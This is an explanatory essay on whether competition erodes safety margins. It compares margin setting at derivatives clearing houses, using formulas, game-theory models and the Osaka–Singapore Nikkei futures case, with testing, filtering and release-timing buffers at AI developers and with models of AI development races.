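# Competition and safety margins at exchanges and AI developers

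## What is a margin at an exchange, and what would be one at an AI developer?

Exchanges for futures and other derivatives require traders to post collateral, called margin, to hold a position. Margin protects the rest of the market if a trader cannot pay. It also ties up money, so an exchange that requires less margin is cheaper to use, and economists and regulators have long worried that rival exchanges will undercut each other on margin. Companies that build advanced AI face a choice that seems similar. They can test a new model for longer and restrict it more tightly than they believe strictly necessary, or they can do less of both and release it sooner.

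### Exchanges, clearing houses and the order of losses

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on a market price, such as the price of oil or the level of a stock index. In a futures contract, for instance, two parties agree today on the price of a trade they will complete later. The exchange brings buyers and sellers together. A clearing house, also called a central counterparty, then becomes the buyer to each seller and the seller to each buyer. If one side fails to pay, the clearing house still owes the other side in full. Only its members, often large banks, deal with it directly, so everyone else trades through a member.

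Central clearing moves the risk of default to other people but does not remove it, as Pirrong (2011) stresses in *The Economics of Central Clearing*. The clearing house therefore needs money to draw on, and it collects margin in two forms. Variation margin covers price changes that have already happened. At least once a day, the clearing house collects it from those whose contracts have lost value and pays it to those whose contracts have gained. Initial margin is collateral against future price changes. Blanck (2025) draws the same distinction in *The role of margins in centrally cleared derivatives markets*. When a member defaults, it stops making payments, and initial margin has to cover the losses from price changes until the clearing house has sold, hedged or transferred the member's positions. Competition over margin means competition over initial margin, since variation margin only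 passes on existing gains and losses.

Futures margin is a bond that both buyer and seller post as security that they will honor the contract. It is usually much smaller than margin on shares, which is a down payment on shares bought with a loan. In the Chicago Fed's *Setting Futures Margins* (1988), the minimum for a speculator in the main US stock index future was $19,000, roughly 15% of the contract's value, when most buyers of shares had to put down 50%.

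If a member defaults, the clearing house draws on its resources in a fixed order, which the industry calls the waterfall. Cont, in *The end of the waterfall*, gives the usual sequence:

1. The defaulter's own margin.
2. The defaulter's contribution to the default fund, a pool that all members pay into.
3. A capped amount of the clearing house's own money, its "skin in the game".
4. The other members' contributions to the default fund.

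The details vary between clearing houses. Under Eurex Clearing's *Default Waterfall*, the clearing house uses a second portion of its own money at the fourth step, together with the other members' contributions. If that runs out, a clearing house can usually call on surviving members for more, up to a limit. After that, only emergency measures remain, such as paying winning traders only part of their gains or cancelling contracts.

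Losses rarely get that far. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the margin that clearing houses held from it covered the resulting losses several times over, according to *Cleared Margin Setting at Selected CCPs* (2016), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study based on interviews at six large clearing houses. But in Hong Kong, margin on futures on the Hang Seng stock index kept up with price swings only until the crash of October 1987, when losses exceeded it.

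No clearing house asks for enough margin to cover every conceivable loss, because margin is expensive for the people who post it. They generally have to hand over cash or government bonds, which, as Pirrong notes, earn less than the money could have earned elsewhere. So the clearing house picks a level of loss for margin to cover and leaves larger losses to the rest of the waterfall.

### How the calculation works

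CCP12 (2018), the clearing houses' global association, singles out two settings in its primer on initial margin. One is the confidence level, the share of possible outcomes that the margin should cover. The other is the liquidation period, the number of days that the clearing house expects to need to close or hedge a defaulter's position. Add an estimate of how much the price moves in a day, and the simplest version of the calculation is

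margin = contract value × z × σ × √h

Here σ (sigma) is daily volatility, the standard deviation of daily percentage price changes, and h is the liquidation period in days. The multiplier z is the number of standard deviations that a loss stays within in a chosen share of cases, called the confidence level. On a normal bell curve, z is 2.33 for 99% and 2.58 for 99.5%. The formula uses the square root of h because daily moves partly cancel out. If each day's move is independent of the last, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so two days carry about 1.41 times the risk of one day rather than twice.

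Take a contract worth 100,000 with a daily volatility of 1.2%. One standard deviation is then 1,200 a day, and the margin comes out as follows, to the nearest ten:

| Confidence level | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,790 | 3,950 | 6,240 |
| 99.5% | 3,090 | 4,370 | 6,910 |

Going from 99% confidence over one day (about 2,800) to 99.5% over two days (about 4,370) raises the margin by 57%, though the contract and its risk are the same. The extra day alone adds 41%, and the higher confidence level alone adds 11%. ICE Clear Europe, a clearing house, lists 99% and two days for energy contracts, and 99.5% with five or seven days for credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. UK rules taken over from the EU, in *Chapter VI Margins*, set minimums for both the confidence level and the number of days.

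Suppose the holder of this contract defaults, and the price moves 5% against the position before the clearing house can close it. The loss is 5,000. With a margin of 4,370, 630 of that passes to the next layers of the waterfall, compared with 2,210 if the margin is 2,790. The loss is the same size with a thinner margin, but more of it passes towards the clearing house and the other members.

The formula is a simplification, and not always a safe one. The square-root rule is correct only if daily returns are independent and follow the same normal distribution (Daníelsson and Zigrand, 2005, *On time-scaling of risk and the square–root–of–time rule*), but real prices sometimes jump. Many clearing houses instead replay past price changes on today's positions, or work out the worst loss across a set of scenarios. They also add charges for positions so large that selling them would move the market.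 European rules leave much of this to the clearing houses, and Boudiaf, Scheicher and Vacirca (2023), in *CCP initial margin models: a peek under the hood*, found that their methods differ considerably. Volatility still accounts for about 90% of the margin requirement, according to the interviews in *Cleared Margin Setting at Selected CCPs*.

### Published margin and hidden caution

Volatility is also the only ingredient that a clearing house has to estimate rather than look up, and there are many defensible ways to estimate it from past prices.

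Murphy, Vasios and Vause (2014), in *An investigation into the procyclicality of risk-based initial margin models*, show how much can hang on one parameter. In one of their models, the estimate of variance is a weighted average of the previous estimate and the square of the latest return. A "decay factor" sets the weight on the previous estimate. At 0.99, a price shock takes about 69 trading days to lose half its influence; at 0.90, it takes about a week and a half. They ran the model on four years of US stock index returns from 2009, for a position that started at $100. Peak margin was $2.80 with a factor of 0.99, $4.50 with 0.96 and $6.40 with 0.90. (The higher peak does not make 0.90 the more cautious choice overall, because the margin also drops faster when markets calm down.)

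Other choices do make margins more cautious. The Chicago study found that some clearing houses look back over one year of prices and others over as many as ten. Several deliberately keep days from the 2008 crisis, or even the 1987 crash, in their data. They also set minimum margins and tend to round up. A label such as "99% over two days" does not show this added caution, so a clearing house can remove it without changing the label. If dropping a crisis year from the data cuts the volatility estimate in the example from 1.2% to 0.9%, the two-day margin at 99% falls from 3,950 to 2,960.

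Traders would notice the lower margin at once, since they have to post it, but they would find it harder to tell why it fell. Margin can fall because the market has become calmer or because the clearing house has become less careful, and the published amount looks the same in both cases. The stated confidence level does not show which happened. Cont reports differences of up to 50% in the margin that clearing houses require for identical portfolios, and notes that 99.75% confidence under a normal distribution can be less conservative than 99% under one that allows for more extreme moves. In 1988 the Chicago Fed could describe futures margin as the largest expected one-day move "plus a cushion", but in a modern model much of the cushion is spread across the model's settings.

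A clearing house can check its margin by back-testing, which means counting breaches, the days on which a position lost more than the margin held against it. At 99% coverage, a year of 250 trading days should bring two or three. The check is fairly coarse, though. Murphy and colleagues cite a benchmark from bank regulation that presumes a problem at ten or more breaches in a year. A clearing house whose margin covered only 98% of days would expect five, and if breaches were independent it would reach ten in about 3% of years. If daily gains and losses followed a normal curve, its margin would be about 12% smaller than 99% coverage requires. Members have other ways to examine the margin model. According to CCP12, many clearing houses give them tools to simulate their margin, and some have members' representatives on the committees that assess the model.

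### Safety buffers at an AI developer

An AI developer's safety margin is the caution it exercises beyond the minimum it thinks necessary. Each developer judges that minimum for itself, so two developers with identical published rules can have very different margins.

The closest thing to a published margin at an AI developer is its safety framework, a policy that lists which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, and each has revised it. Developers also tend to publish a "system card", a report on test results and safeguards, with a major new model. Most of the buffer itself lies outside these documents and takes several forms.

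The most measurable margin at an AI developer is the distance between a model's test results and the threshold at which the company considers it dangerous. Imagine a company that requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 60% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Its new model scores 45%, which is 15 points below the threshold. But the score depends on how hard the testers tried. If better prompts, more attempts and some software tools would have raised it to 57%, the buffer is really three points. The company may also believe that the real danger begins at 80% and have set the threshold at 60% to be careful, which adds another 20 points of caution. Developers usually publish some scores and describe their thresholds, at least in words. They much less often publish how far a determined effort would have raised the score, or how they chose a test score to represent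 a real-world danger. Those judgements play the same role as the volatility estimate in an exchange's margin model.

Testing time is a simpler margin. It covers how long a company examines the finished model before release, how many people it assigns, and whether it lets outsiders test the model. System cards list the tests and sometimes name the outside testers, but they rarely give the hours spent.

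The strictness of safeguards is another possible margin. Many developers run filters that estimate the probability that a request seeks help with something dangerous, and block the request if the estimate is above some cut-off. A filter with a 1% cut-off stops more attackers than one with a 10% cut-off, but it also blocks more legitimate users, such as chemistry students. This caution annoys customers every day, which is a burden on the company much as tying up money in margin is a burden on traders. Companies generally say that they have such filters and often report how well they held up under attack. They tend to keep the cut-offs secret, with some reason, since an attacker could use them.

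Monitoring coverage is the share of a model's activity that people or automated systems check for signs of misuse or of the model acting against instructions. A company might check everything or only one conversation in twenty, and it may leave out its own staff's use of unreleased models. Companies seldom publish the figure.

A company's willingness to delay a release when a test result is unclear is the hardest margin to observe. Outsiders rarely know the planned date, so they usually can't tell that a company waited a month for safety reasons unless it announces the delay. They also can't easily tell when managers pushed a launch through over their testers' doubts.

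A developer can reduce most of these safety margins without breaking a published rule. If its framework requires testing before release, it could cut testing from three weeks to three days and still comply, much as a clearing house can use less demanding data and still state a 99% confidence level. The margins also have no common unit, so if a company cuts its testing time and tightens its filters, there is no formula for calculating whether its overall margin has grown or shrunk.

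The table shows which parts of the two kinds of caution correspond, but not how similar they are in practice.

| | Margin at a clearing house | Safety buffer at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The clearing house and its other members, against a defaulter's losses | Users and the public, against misuse of a model or harmful actions by it |
| What lowering it gains | Cheaper trading, and perhaps more business | Earlier release, lower costs and fewer blocked requests, and perhaps more customers |
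| Who sees it | Traders see the amount; members and regulators see more of the model behind it | Outsiders see the framework and selected test results; mostly staff see the rest |
| Who pays if it fails | The defaulter, then the clearing house up to a cap, then the other members | The people harmed, and the developer so far as courts, regulators or customers make it pay |

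## When does theory say that competition lowers safety standards?

Whether competition reduces safety margins depends largely on who bears the losses when a margin is too small. A two-player game is enough to show this.

Two exchanges, each with its own clearing house, compete for the same traders. If both keep their margins high, each earns 10. If one cuts its margin alone, it attracts business and earns 16, while its rival earns 4. If both cut, neither takes business from the other, and each earns 10 again. A cut also adds an expected default loss of 8. The exchange that made the cut bears a share s of that loss, and other people bear the rest. After its share of the loss, an exchange earns:

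| | Rival keeps its margin high | Rival cuts its margin |
|---|---|---|
| Keep margin high | 10 | 4 |
| Cut margin | 16 − 8s | 10 − 8s |

Whatever the rival does, cutting brings in 6 more and costs 8s, so it pays whenever s is below 0.75. Suppose s is 0.5. Against a cautious rival, an exchange earns 12 by cutting and 10 by not cutting. Against a rival that has cut, it earns 6 by cutting and 4 by not cutting. So both cut, and each earns 6 instead of 10. The two cuts also cost outsiders a total of 8. Both exchanges cutting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

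The threshold of 0.75 is the gain from cutting divided by the added loss, or 6/8, so a larger gain raises it. If a cut won 9 in business rather than 6, an exchange would cut even if it bore the whole loss. An exchange's choice is the same whether the rest of the loss falls on its rival or on outsiders. If each exchange bears half the loss from its own cut and half the loss from its rival's, each still does better by cutting, and both end up with 2.

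The game leaves out the traders, though. They may avoid an exchange that looks unsafe, and they benefit when a lower margin frees their money for other uses.

### Exchanges whose customers pay for defaults

*Competition Among Exchanges* (Santos and Scheinkman, 2001) presents a model in which traders weigh both of these things. In the basic version of the model, competition does not lower standards.

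The traders in the model want to insure one another. There are two equally likely states of the world. In each state, half the traders have a modest but certain income and the other half usually have a larger one, and the two halves swap roles between states. Every trader would therefore like to pay out in the state where they expect the larger income and receive money in the other. But a trader who expects the larger income has a small chance of a bad draw, which leaves them with less than the modest income. Nobody else can see the draw. "High-quality" traders have a smaller chance of a bad one. Anyone who pays less than they promised suffers a penalty proportional to the shortfall, and exchanges cannot change the penalty.

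An exchange chooses the margin per contract and how much it pays the winning side for each unit the losing side promised. It pays less than one unit so that it can cover defaults. Anyone can open an exchange, so competition drives profits to zero. Each trader uses only one exchange, and each exchange offers only one contract.

In this set-up, traders pay for defaults themselves through a lower payout. An exchange that raises its margin from zero makes its unlucky traders hand over more collateral at the worst time. But traders also take smaller positions, which makes the lucky ones more willing to pay in full and so raises the payout. Traders gain more from the higher payout than they lose in collateral until the margin is just high enough that every lucky trader pays in full. Beyond that level, extra margin only takes more from the unlucky. When exchanges can observe traders' quality, competition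 leads them to set the margin at exactly that level, because an exchange that asked for more or less would lose its traders to a rival. A planner restricted to the same kinds of contract and penalty could not do better.

A monopolist would ask for no margin. It profits by offering a worse payout, which leads traders to take smaller positions. Smaller positions make default less tempting, so the monopolist needs less collateral. In one of the paper's numerical examples, low-quality traders have an 8.4% chance of a bad draw, and competing exchanges ask them for a margin of 29%. By the paper's formula, about 6.0% of what these traders owe goes unpaid under competition, and at least 8.4% under monopoly.

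Things get more complicated when only the traders know their own quality. The effect then depends on how heavy the penalty for default is.

When the penalty for not paying is heavy, traders mostly pay anyway, and high-quality and low-quality traders face similar margins. Low-quality traders would then want to join the high-quality exchange for its better payout. To keep them out, that exchange sets its margin higher than its own traders need, so private information raises the safety standard in this case.

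With a light penalty, traders are strongly tempted to take a large position and default. In the example, competing exchanges that could observe quality would ask high-quality traders for a 57% margin and low-quality traders for 29%. Low-quality traders get the lower margin because they are more likely to have the bad draw, when giving up collateral hurts most. But a high-quality trader would rather use the 29% exchange, where they would take a position of 0.77 instead of 0.63 and pay only 0.63 of it even when lucky. To keep them away, the low-margin exchange makes its contract worse by cutting the margin to 26%, which lowers the payout from 0.94 to 0.90. Private information therefore lowers the standard slightly when the penalty is light. It has no effect for intermediate penalties.

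These results assume that traders notice the risk of default and bear all of its cost. Some evidence supports the first assumption. In 1979 and 1980 the Hunt brothers built up enormous positions in silver futures, and limits in Chicago pushed most of their trading to New York. Santos and Scheinkman report earlier research that found the gap between silver futures prices in the two cities widened when the brothers ran into trouble and narrowed on good news about them. The second assumption fails if a central bank has to rescue a clearing house. Santos and Scheinkman's model doesn't include a general crisis, and they accept that the need for such rescues could justify official standards.

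They also suggest that established exchanges call for common minimum margins out of self-interest. If an exchange has fixed costs, a minimum can push low-margin traders into the same exchange as high-margin traders, where the low-margin traders help pay those costs. High-margin traders can gain from this at the low-margin traders' expense, and so can an exchange with an advantage in serving high-margin traders.

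### Clearing houses that each see part of a position

Large dealers in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments, often over several years, use more than one clearing house. *Hidden Illiquidity with Multiple Central Counterparties* (Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan, 2015) examines how this affects margin. If a dealer defaults, its clearing house has to replace the dealer's positions, and a large trade moves the price. In a simple case where each unit traded moves the price by 1, replacing 10 units moves it by 10 and costs an extra 10 × 10 = 100, while replacing 5 units costs an extra 5 × 5 = 25. A sensible margin therefore rises more than in proportion to the size of the position.

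That gives the dealer a reason to split the position. With all 10 units at one clearing house, it posts 100 in margin. With 5 units at each of two, it posts 25 at each, or 50 in total. But if the dealer defaults, both clearing houses trade at once and the price moves by 10, not 5, so each loses 50 and holds only 25 in margin. Splitting the position halves the total margin without reducing the total risk, even though each clearing house has charged correctly for the position it can see.

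Two clearing houses that know this can correct for it by charging double. They do not even need to charge the same. If G is the true price impact per unit, and F₁ and F₂ are the impacts that each builds into its margin, together they collect the right amount when

1/F₁ + 1/F₂ = 1/G

The clearing house that charges more attracts the smaller part of the position, and its higher charge makes up for the larger part, which it cannot see.

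This works only if both clearing houses have the same estimate of G. Suppose one estimates that each unit moves the price by 1.2, and the other estimates 1. The dealer sends more than half of its position to the cheaper one. The more cautious clearing house now holds a smaller share of the position, but it still expects the whole position to be liquidated in a default, so it needs more margin per unit. It raises its charge, and the dealer moves more business away. Under the paper's adjustment rule, the cautious clearing house's share of the position falls from 45% to 29% after four rounds, 14% after nine, and eventually zero. The other clearing house ends up with all 10 units and a margin of 100, but a default would cost 120 if the cautious estimate is right.

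Glasserman and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, although neither clearing house sets out to undercut the other. Each tries to collect exactly the margin it thinks it needs, and dealers take their business to the one with the lower estimate. This does no harm if the lower estimate is correct. But price impact in a dealer's default is hard to learn from past data, so the clearing house that wins the business may just be the more optimistic one. The result also assumes that dealers care only about their total margin. A dealer who worried about the clearing house's safety, like the traders in Santos and Scheinkman's model, might keep some business with the more cautious one.

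Krahnen and Pelizzon (2016), in *"Predatory" Margins and the Regulation and Supervision of Central Counterparty Clearing Houses*, warn of deliberate undercutting, though they offer no mathematical model. When a clearing house handles more of a member's trades, more of them offset one another, so it can ask for less margin at the same level of safety. Large clearing houses therefore have an advantage over small ones, and the market tends towards monopoly, which makes early market share valuable. A clearing house might cut its margin below the safe level for a while, drive out its competitors and recover the money later. All of them may be cutting at once, and governments that would have to step in bear part of the resulting risk of a collapse. In the two-exchange game, this corresponds to a low s and a large prize.

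The comparison with predatory pricing is a little loose. A shop that sells below cost loses income, but initial margin is collateral that traders get back, so a clearing house with a monopoly would have to profit from it mainly through fees. It would also need to keep new competitors out. Krahnen and Pelizzon acknowledge having no hard evidence of growing competition in the industry.

Li's *CCP Competition, Margins, and Crowding in US Treasury Market*, published in the *Journal of Futures Markets*, is more favourable to competition. It models competing clearing houses for US government debt. The clearing houses first commit to fees, margin levels, discounts for positions that offset each other, and the decay factor in their volatility estimate. Members then decide where to hold their positions, knowing that margin calls cost them money. Finally, the clearing houses incur penalties for extreme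 losses and for concentrated positions. In this model, a well-capitalised monopoly does better than competition only under extreme crowding, when members' positions are unusually alike. Larger discounts for offsetting positions lower the chance of joint default, even though they reduce the margin that members post. The penalties probably matter a great deal to the result, since they make the clearing houses pay for some of the risk they create.

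### Races to build the most powerful AI

Models of AI competition usually assume a larger prize and a worse disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model. In it, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Safety precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and emphasises that a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

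The arithmetic is short when there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Let a team's speed be its capability minus its safety level, and let the safety level be the probability of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster. If its rival does, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. The leading team is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety level s. The other team can win only by going below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is about s − Δ. By letting the leader win it gets (1 − e)s. It stays behind if

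s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. At that maximum, the chance of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1. It falls to 60% if enmity is 0.5, and rises to 95% if enmity stays at 1 but the lead shrinks to 0.05.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the best two are likely to be closer together in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so at an enmity of 1 the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Teams also create more danger when they know more about each other, a finding that *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front, and the leader has to respond. A team that knows nothing about its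 rivals can't tell whether a cut would change who wins, but it knows the cut would make its own victory more dangerous.

The result that knowing about a rival can be dangerous comes from a race that teams run once, with no chance to react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models firms that choose their speed over time and learn after a delay what their rivals have been doing. It is always an equilibrium for every firm to race. When the danger is great enough, it is also an equilibrium for every firm to hold back, however long the delay. At intermediate levels of danger the delay matters, because firms hold back for fear that their rivals will find out and start racing too. Disclosing the capabilities of undeployed models shortens the delay, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

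*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work that people do. In the paper's model, spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and the probability of catastrophe rises. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

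That can be rational, as a small example shows. Suppose AGI is worth 20 to the firm that builds it safely, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. The winner can expect 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. A firm that stays out while others build AGI at the same level of risk can expect −30, because it faces the same catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part. This is similar to the version of the two-exchange game in which half of each loss falls on the rival. In the model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower also leads its competitors to slow down.

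Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. Dziuda and her co-authors find that when there are few firms, more resources can make each of them safer, because they can then spend on safety as well as speed.

More competitors do not mean more danger in every model. In earlier work, Polborn (2025) analysed a contest in which the danger requires at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. All players choose the same level of risky activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends on details such as whether newcomers split a fixed pool of resources.

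A firm in a race may take enormous risks even when it alone bears the loss. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026), two companies race for a prize over several rounds. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game. Unsafe choices also raise the company's own chance of losing everything at the end, up to a maximum. If each company has to be either always safe or always unsafe, and the maximum is below about 51%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Between 51% and 92%, both being safe is also an equilibrium, and above 92% it is the only one. At a maximum of 50%, two safe companies have an expected payoff of 59 each. Either could raise its own to 60.8 by switching to unsafe while its rival stayed safe, but if both switch, the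 expected payoff falls to 34 each.

Tan (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *The Suicide Region*. In his model, the race to AGI stops only if developers themselves bear enough of the cost of ruin, and he derives the level of private liability at which waiting becomes worthwhile again. It is unclear whether any real court or insurer could impose that much liability.

### Releasing early, or waiting for someone else to

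Most decisions at AI companies are more routine than a single race to AGI. A company with a product that might be unsafe has to decide whether to release it now or test it for longer. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two firms over two periods.

A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product causes harm, for which the firm bears some liability, and leaves the market after one period. A firm can release at once and learn for certain whether its product is safe, or wait and run a test that catches some or all unsafe products. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market after the other enters. The two products' risks may be correlated, because many AI systems share the same foundations.

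Suppose two firms have a perfect safety test, each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the liability for an unsafe product is 1. Releasing at once loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 − 0.55), and the firms learn nothing from it that they would not learn from the test. If they could coordinate, both would wait. But suppose a firm that releases before its rival secures 90% of the later market. If the two risks are independent, both products are safe about 20% of the time and the head start is worth 0.08, which is too little to justify releasing alone. If the rival releases, however, the two firms share the market and the first-period loss, so releasing loses only 0.05 and becomes worthwhile. Both may therefore wait or both may rush, and the authors attribute the rush to "fear of missing out". If the risks are perfectly correlated, both products are safe 45% of the time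 and the head start is worth 0.18, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.

The result depends heavily on the first-mover advantage. If an early release secured only 60% of the later market, the head start would be worth at most 0.045 and both firms would wait.

Competition can also make firms delay releasing a product. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, 60% of products are unsafe, the test catches three quarters of those, and an early release secures 60% of the market. A firm that releases alone expects to earn 0.04, while its rival, which enters only if the product proves safe, expects 0.16. If both wait and rely on their tests, each expects about 0.07. Neither wants to release first, although together they would earn more if one did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because it lowers the firms' combined profits, but the public may benefit from it.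 When the harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that it is generally best if both firms wait.

Liability alone does not fix the problem in this model. Choi and colleagues calculate that a single firm's choice would match society's if its liability equaled the harm to society divided by the sum of 1 and the consumer benefit per unit of profit. If an accident would cost society 12, and consumers gain 2 for every 1 of profit, this liability is 4. But two competing firms facing it can still release too early, because each wants to get ahead of the other. The first-mover advantage has to shrink too, or a regulator has to control the timing directly.

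*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a closer AI counterpart to Santos and Scheinkman's model of exchanges. It describes a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. The risks Tsoy considers include toxic output and misinformation, many of which customers can notice.

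### Where the two groups of models agree

Models of exchanges and of AI developers both predict lower safety when a firm can take something valuable from a rival by cutting its safety margin, and the gain exceeds the firm's own share of the added loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the pressure to race in AI into a contest for the prize, a hazard that falls on others, and firms' preference for earlier rewards.

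The prediction also requires that nobody punishes a cut in safety standards. Customers can punish it by leaving, as in Santos and Scheinkman's model, and rivals can punish it by abandoning their own restraint, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Whoever punishes the cut has to notice it in time. Customers also need a reason to care, which they have only if they bear some of the loss or the seller makes them pay for it.

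The number of competitors alone is a poor predictor of safety standards. An exchange with no rivals sets margins too low in Santos and Scheinkman's model, whereas a lone AI developer faces no pressure from rivals to lower its standards. Who bears the loss matters more, and this can differ between two products of the same company. A chatbot that insults its users drives them to a competitor, so competition should make it more polite. If a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will never have been customers, so competition gives the developer little reason to prevent the harm.

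## Does trading move to the exchange that asks for less margin?

An exchange gains from lowering its margin only if doing so brings it more trading. In the early 1990s, traders could buy and sell almost the same Japanese stock futures contract in Osaka or Singapore, and the margins at the two exchanges came to differ widely.

### Osaka more than triples its margin

The contract was a future on the Nikkei 225, an average of the prices of 225 leading Japanese shares. Singapore's futures exchange, SIMEX, introduced it in 1986, and the Osaka Securities Exchange followed in 1988. Osaka quickly became the main market. In 1990 its Nikkei future overtook the leading US stock index future and had the highest trading value in the world, according to a history published by JPX, which now owns the exchange.

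Japanese share prices collapsed the same year. Bongartz (1995) recounts in *Some Evidence on the Re-Regulation of Japanese Equity Derivatives Markets* that stock investors, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the Ministry of Finance blamed the futures. The Tokyo exchange also had a commercial grievance, because it earned most of its income from commissions on share trading and was losing money while Osaka profited from futures. Under this pressure, Osaka raised the margin for customers from 9% to 30% of a contract's value in four steps. It usually changed other rules in the same month as an increase.

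| Month | Customer margin | Other changes that month |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | 15% | Tighter price limits |
| January 1991 | 20% | None |
| June 1991 | 25% | Tighter price limits, more reporting by arbitrage traders |
| December 1991 | 30% | Tighter price limits late in the day |

The margin for the exchange's own members eventually rose from 6% to 25%. Bongartz describes Osaka's increases as an attempt to steer investors back to shares by making futures more expensive. They were not a response to a new estimate of risk.

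Osaka's higher margins mattered more to some traders than to others. The exchange required part of the margin in cash, on which it paid no interest, and it raised this part for customers from 3% of the contract's value to 13%. At an interest rate of 5%, a customer who held a position for three months lost an extra 0.125% of its value in interest. A speculator hoping for a 10% rise in share prices would barely notice that, but an arbitrageur, who buys in one market and sells in another to profit from small price gaps, might lose much of the profit. Margin also limits the size of a position. With 30 million yen of collateral, a customer could hold contracts worth 333 million yen at a 9% margin, but only 100 million yen at 30%.

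Average monthly trading volume in Osaka fell 43%, from 1.4 million contracts between January 1990 and December 1991 to 0.8 million between January 1992 and August 1993. Over the same years, Singapore's volume and market share grew.

The timing makes it hard to attribute all of this to margin. The higher average already includes the months after the first three increases, which took the margin from 9% to 25%. A two-year average could, however, hide a decline towards the end. The lower average starts just after the fourth increase, but much else changed in 1992. Commissions on futures doubled in March. In August the ministry asked banks to stop selling futures as a hedge for their shares, and Bongartz dates the shrinking of the market from this request. In December the ministry restricted securities firms' trading on their own account.

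Osaka had also become a frustrating place to trade. When buy and sell orders were out of balance, the exchange let the indicated price move only in small steps. At first it could move 90 points in five minutes, but from June 1991 it could move only 30, roughly 0.1% of the index. If share prices fell by several hundred points, futures trading stopped until the futures price caught up, and customers who needed a hedge in the meantime could not get one. Osaka's electronic system also struggled with sudden rushes of orders.

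Bongartz gives four main reasons why trading moved to Singapore. Singapore's traders matched orders smoothly by shouting them across a trading pit, and the exchange had no daily price limit. It reduced the margin for customers whose positions offset each other, whereas Osaka required full margin on both sides. It also promoted its contract aggressively. The level of Osaka's margin is not one of the four reasons, though Bongartz includes higher trading costs among the causes elsewhere in his paper.

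Singapore gained volume even though it raised its margin from about 11% to about 15%, the highest for any future on the exchange. Tse (1995), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Nikkei Stock Average Futures*, estimated how much margin the contract's price swings required and concluded that Singapore's requirements appeared adequate. Singapore's margin, though lower than Osaka's, was therefore not obviously careless. Osaka may have been asking for more than safety required.

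Japanese officials tried to close the gap by persuading Singapore to tighten its rules. Bongartz presumes they wanted Singapore to raise margins and commissions to Osaka's level. Talks ran from autumn 1992 into spring 1993 without agreement. Singapore had little reason to agree, since Nikkei futures made up a large part of its business.

### Separating margin from everything else

Because Osaka and Singapore changed their margins separately, Ito and Lin (1996), in *Race to the Center*, could compare trading volume, returns and price volatility on both exchanges when one changed its margin. When an exchange raised its margin, its volume fell and some trading moved to its rival. The changes had no systematic effect on returns or volatility, which suggests that Osaka's campaign did little to calm prices. Ito and Lin attribute Osaka's lost market share only partly to its higher trading costs,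 of which margin was just one.

Osaka's record alone would be weak evidence for these findings. The exchange tightened its price limits in the same month as three of its four margin increases, so only the January 1991 increase can be separated from a change in price limits. Singapore's margin changes add some evidence, but studies reach different conclusions about them. In *The trading dynamics of close-substitute futures markets*, Chng (2004) found that Osaka's margin policy affected trading on both exchanges. In the 2001 conference version, Singapore's policy seemed to affect only Singapore's own volume, whereas Ito and Lin report that trade shifts to the competing exchange.

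Chng also found that new information tended to show up first in Singapore's prices, even though Osaka was the larger market, so Singapore offered traders more than a lower cost. Because a margin change at one exchange can affect another, Chng recommends that policymakers coordinate such changes or at least warn each other. The conference version points out that coordination is difficult if exchanges use margin to win business, because they would have to agree on one of the terms they compete on.

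### What the Barings collapse adds

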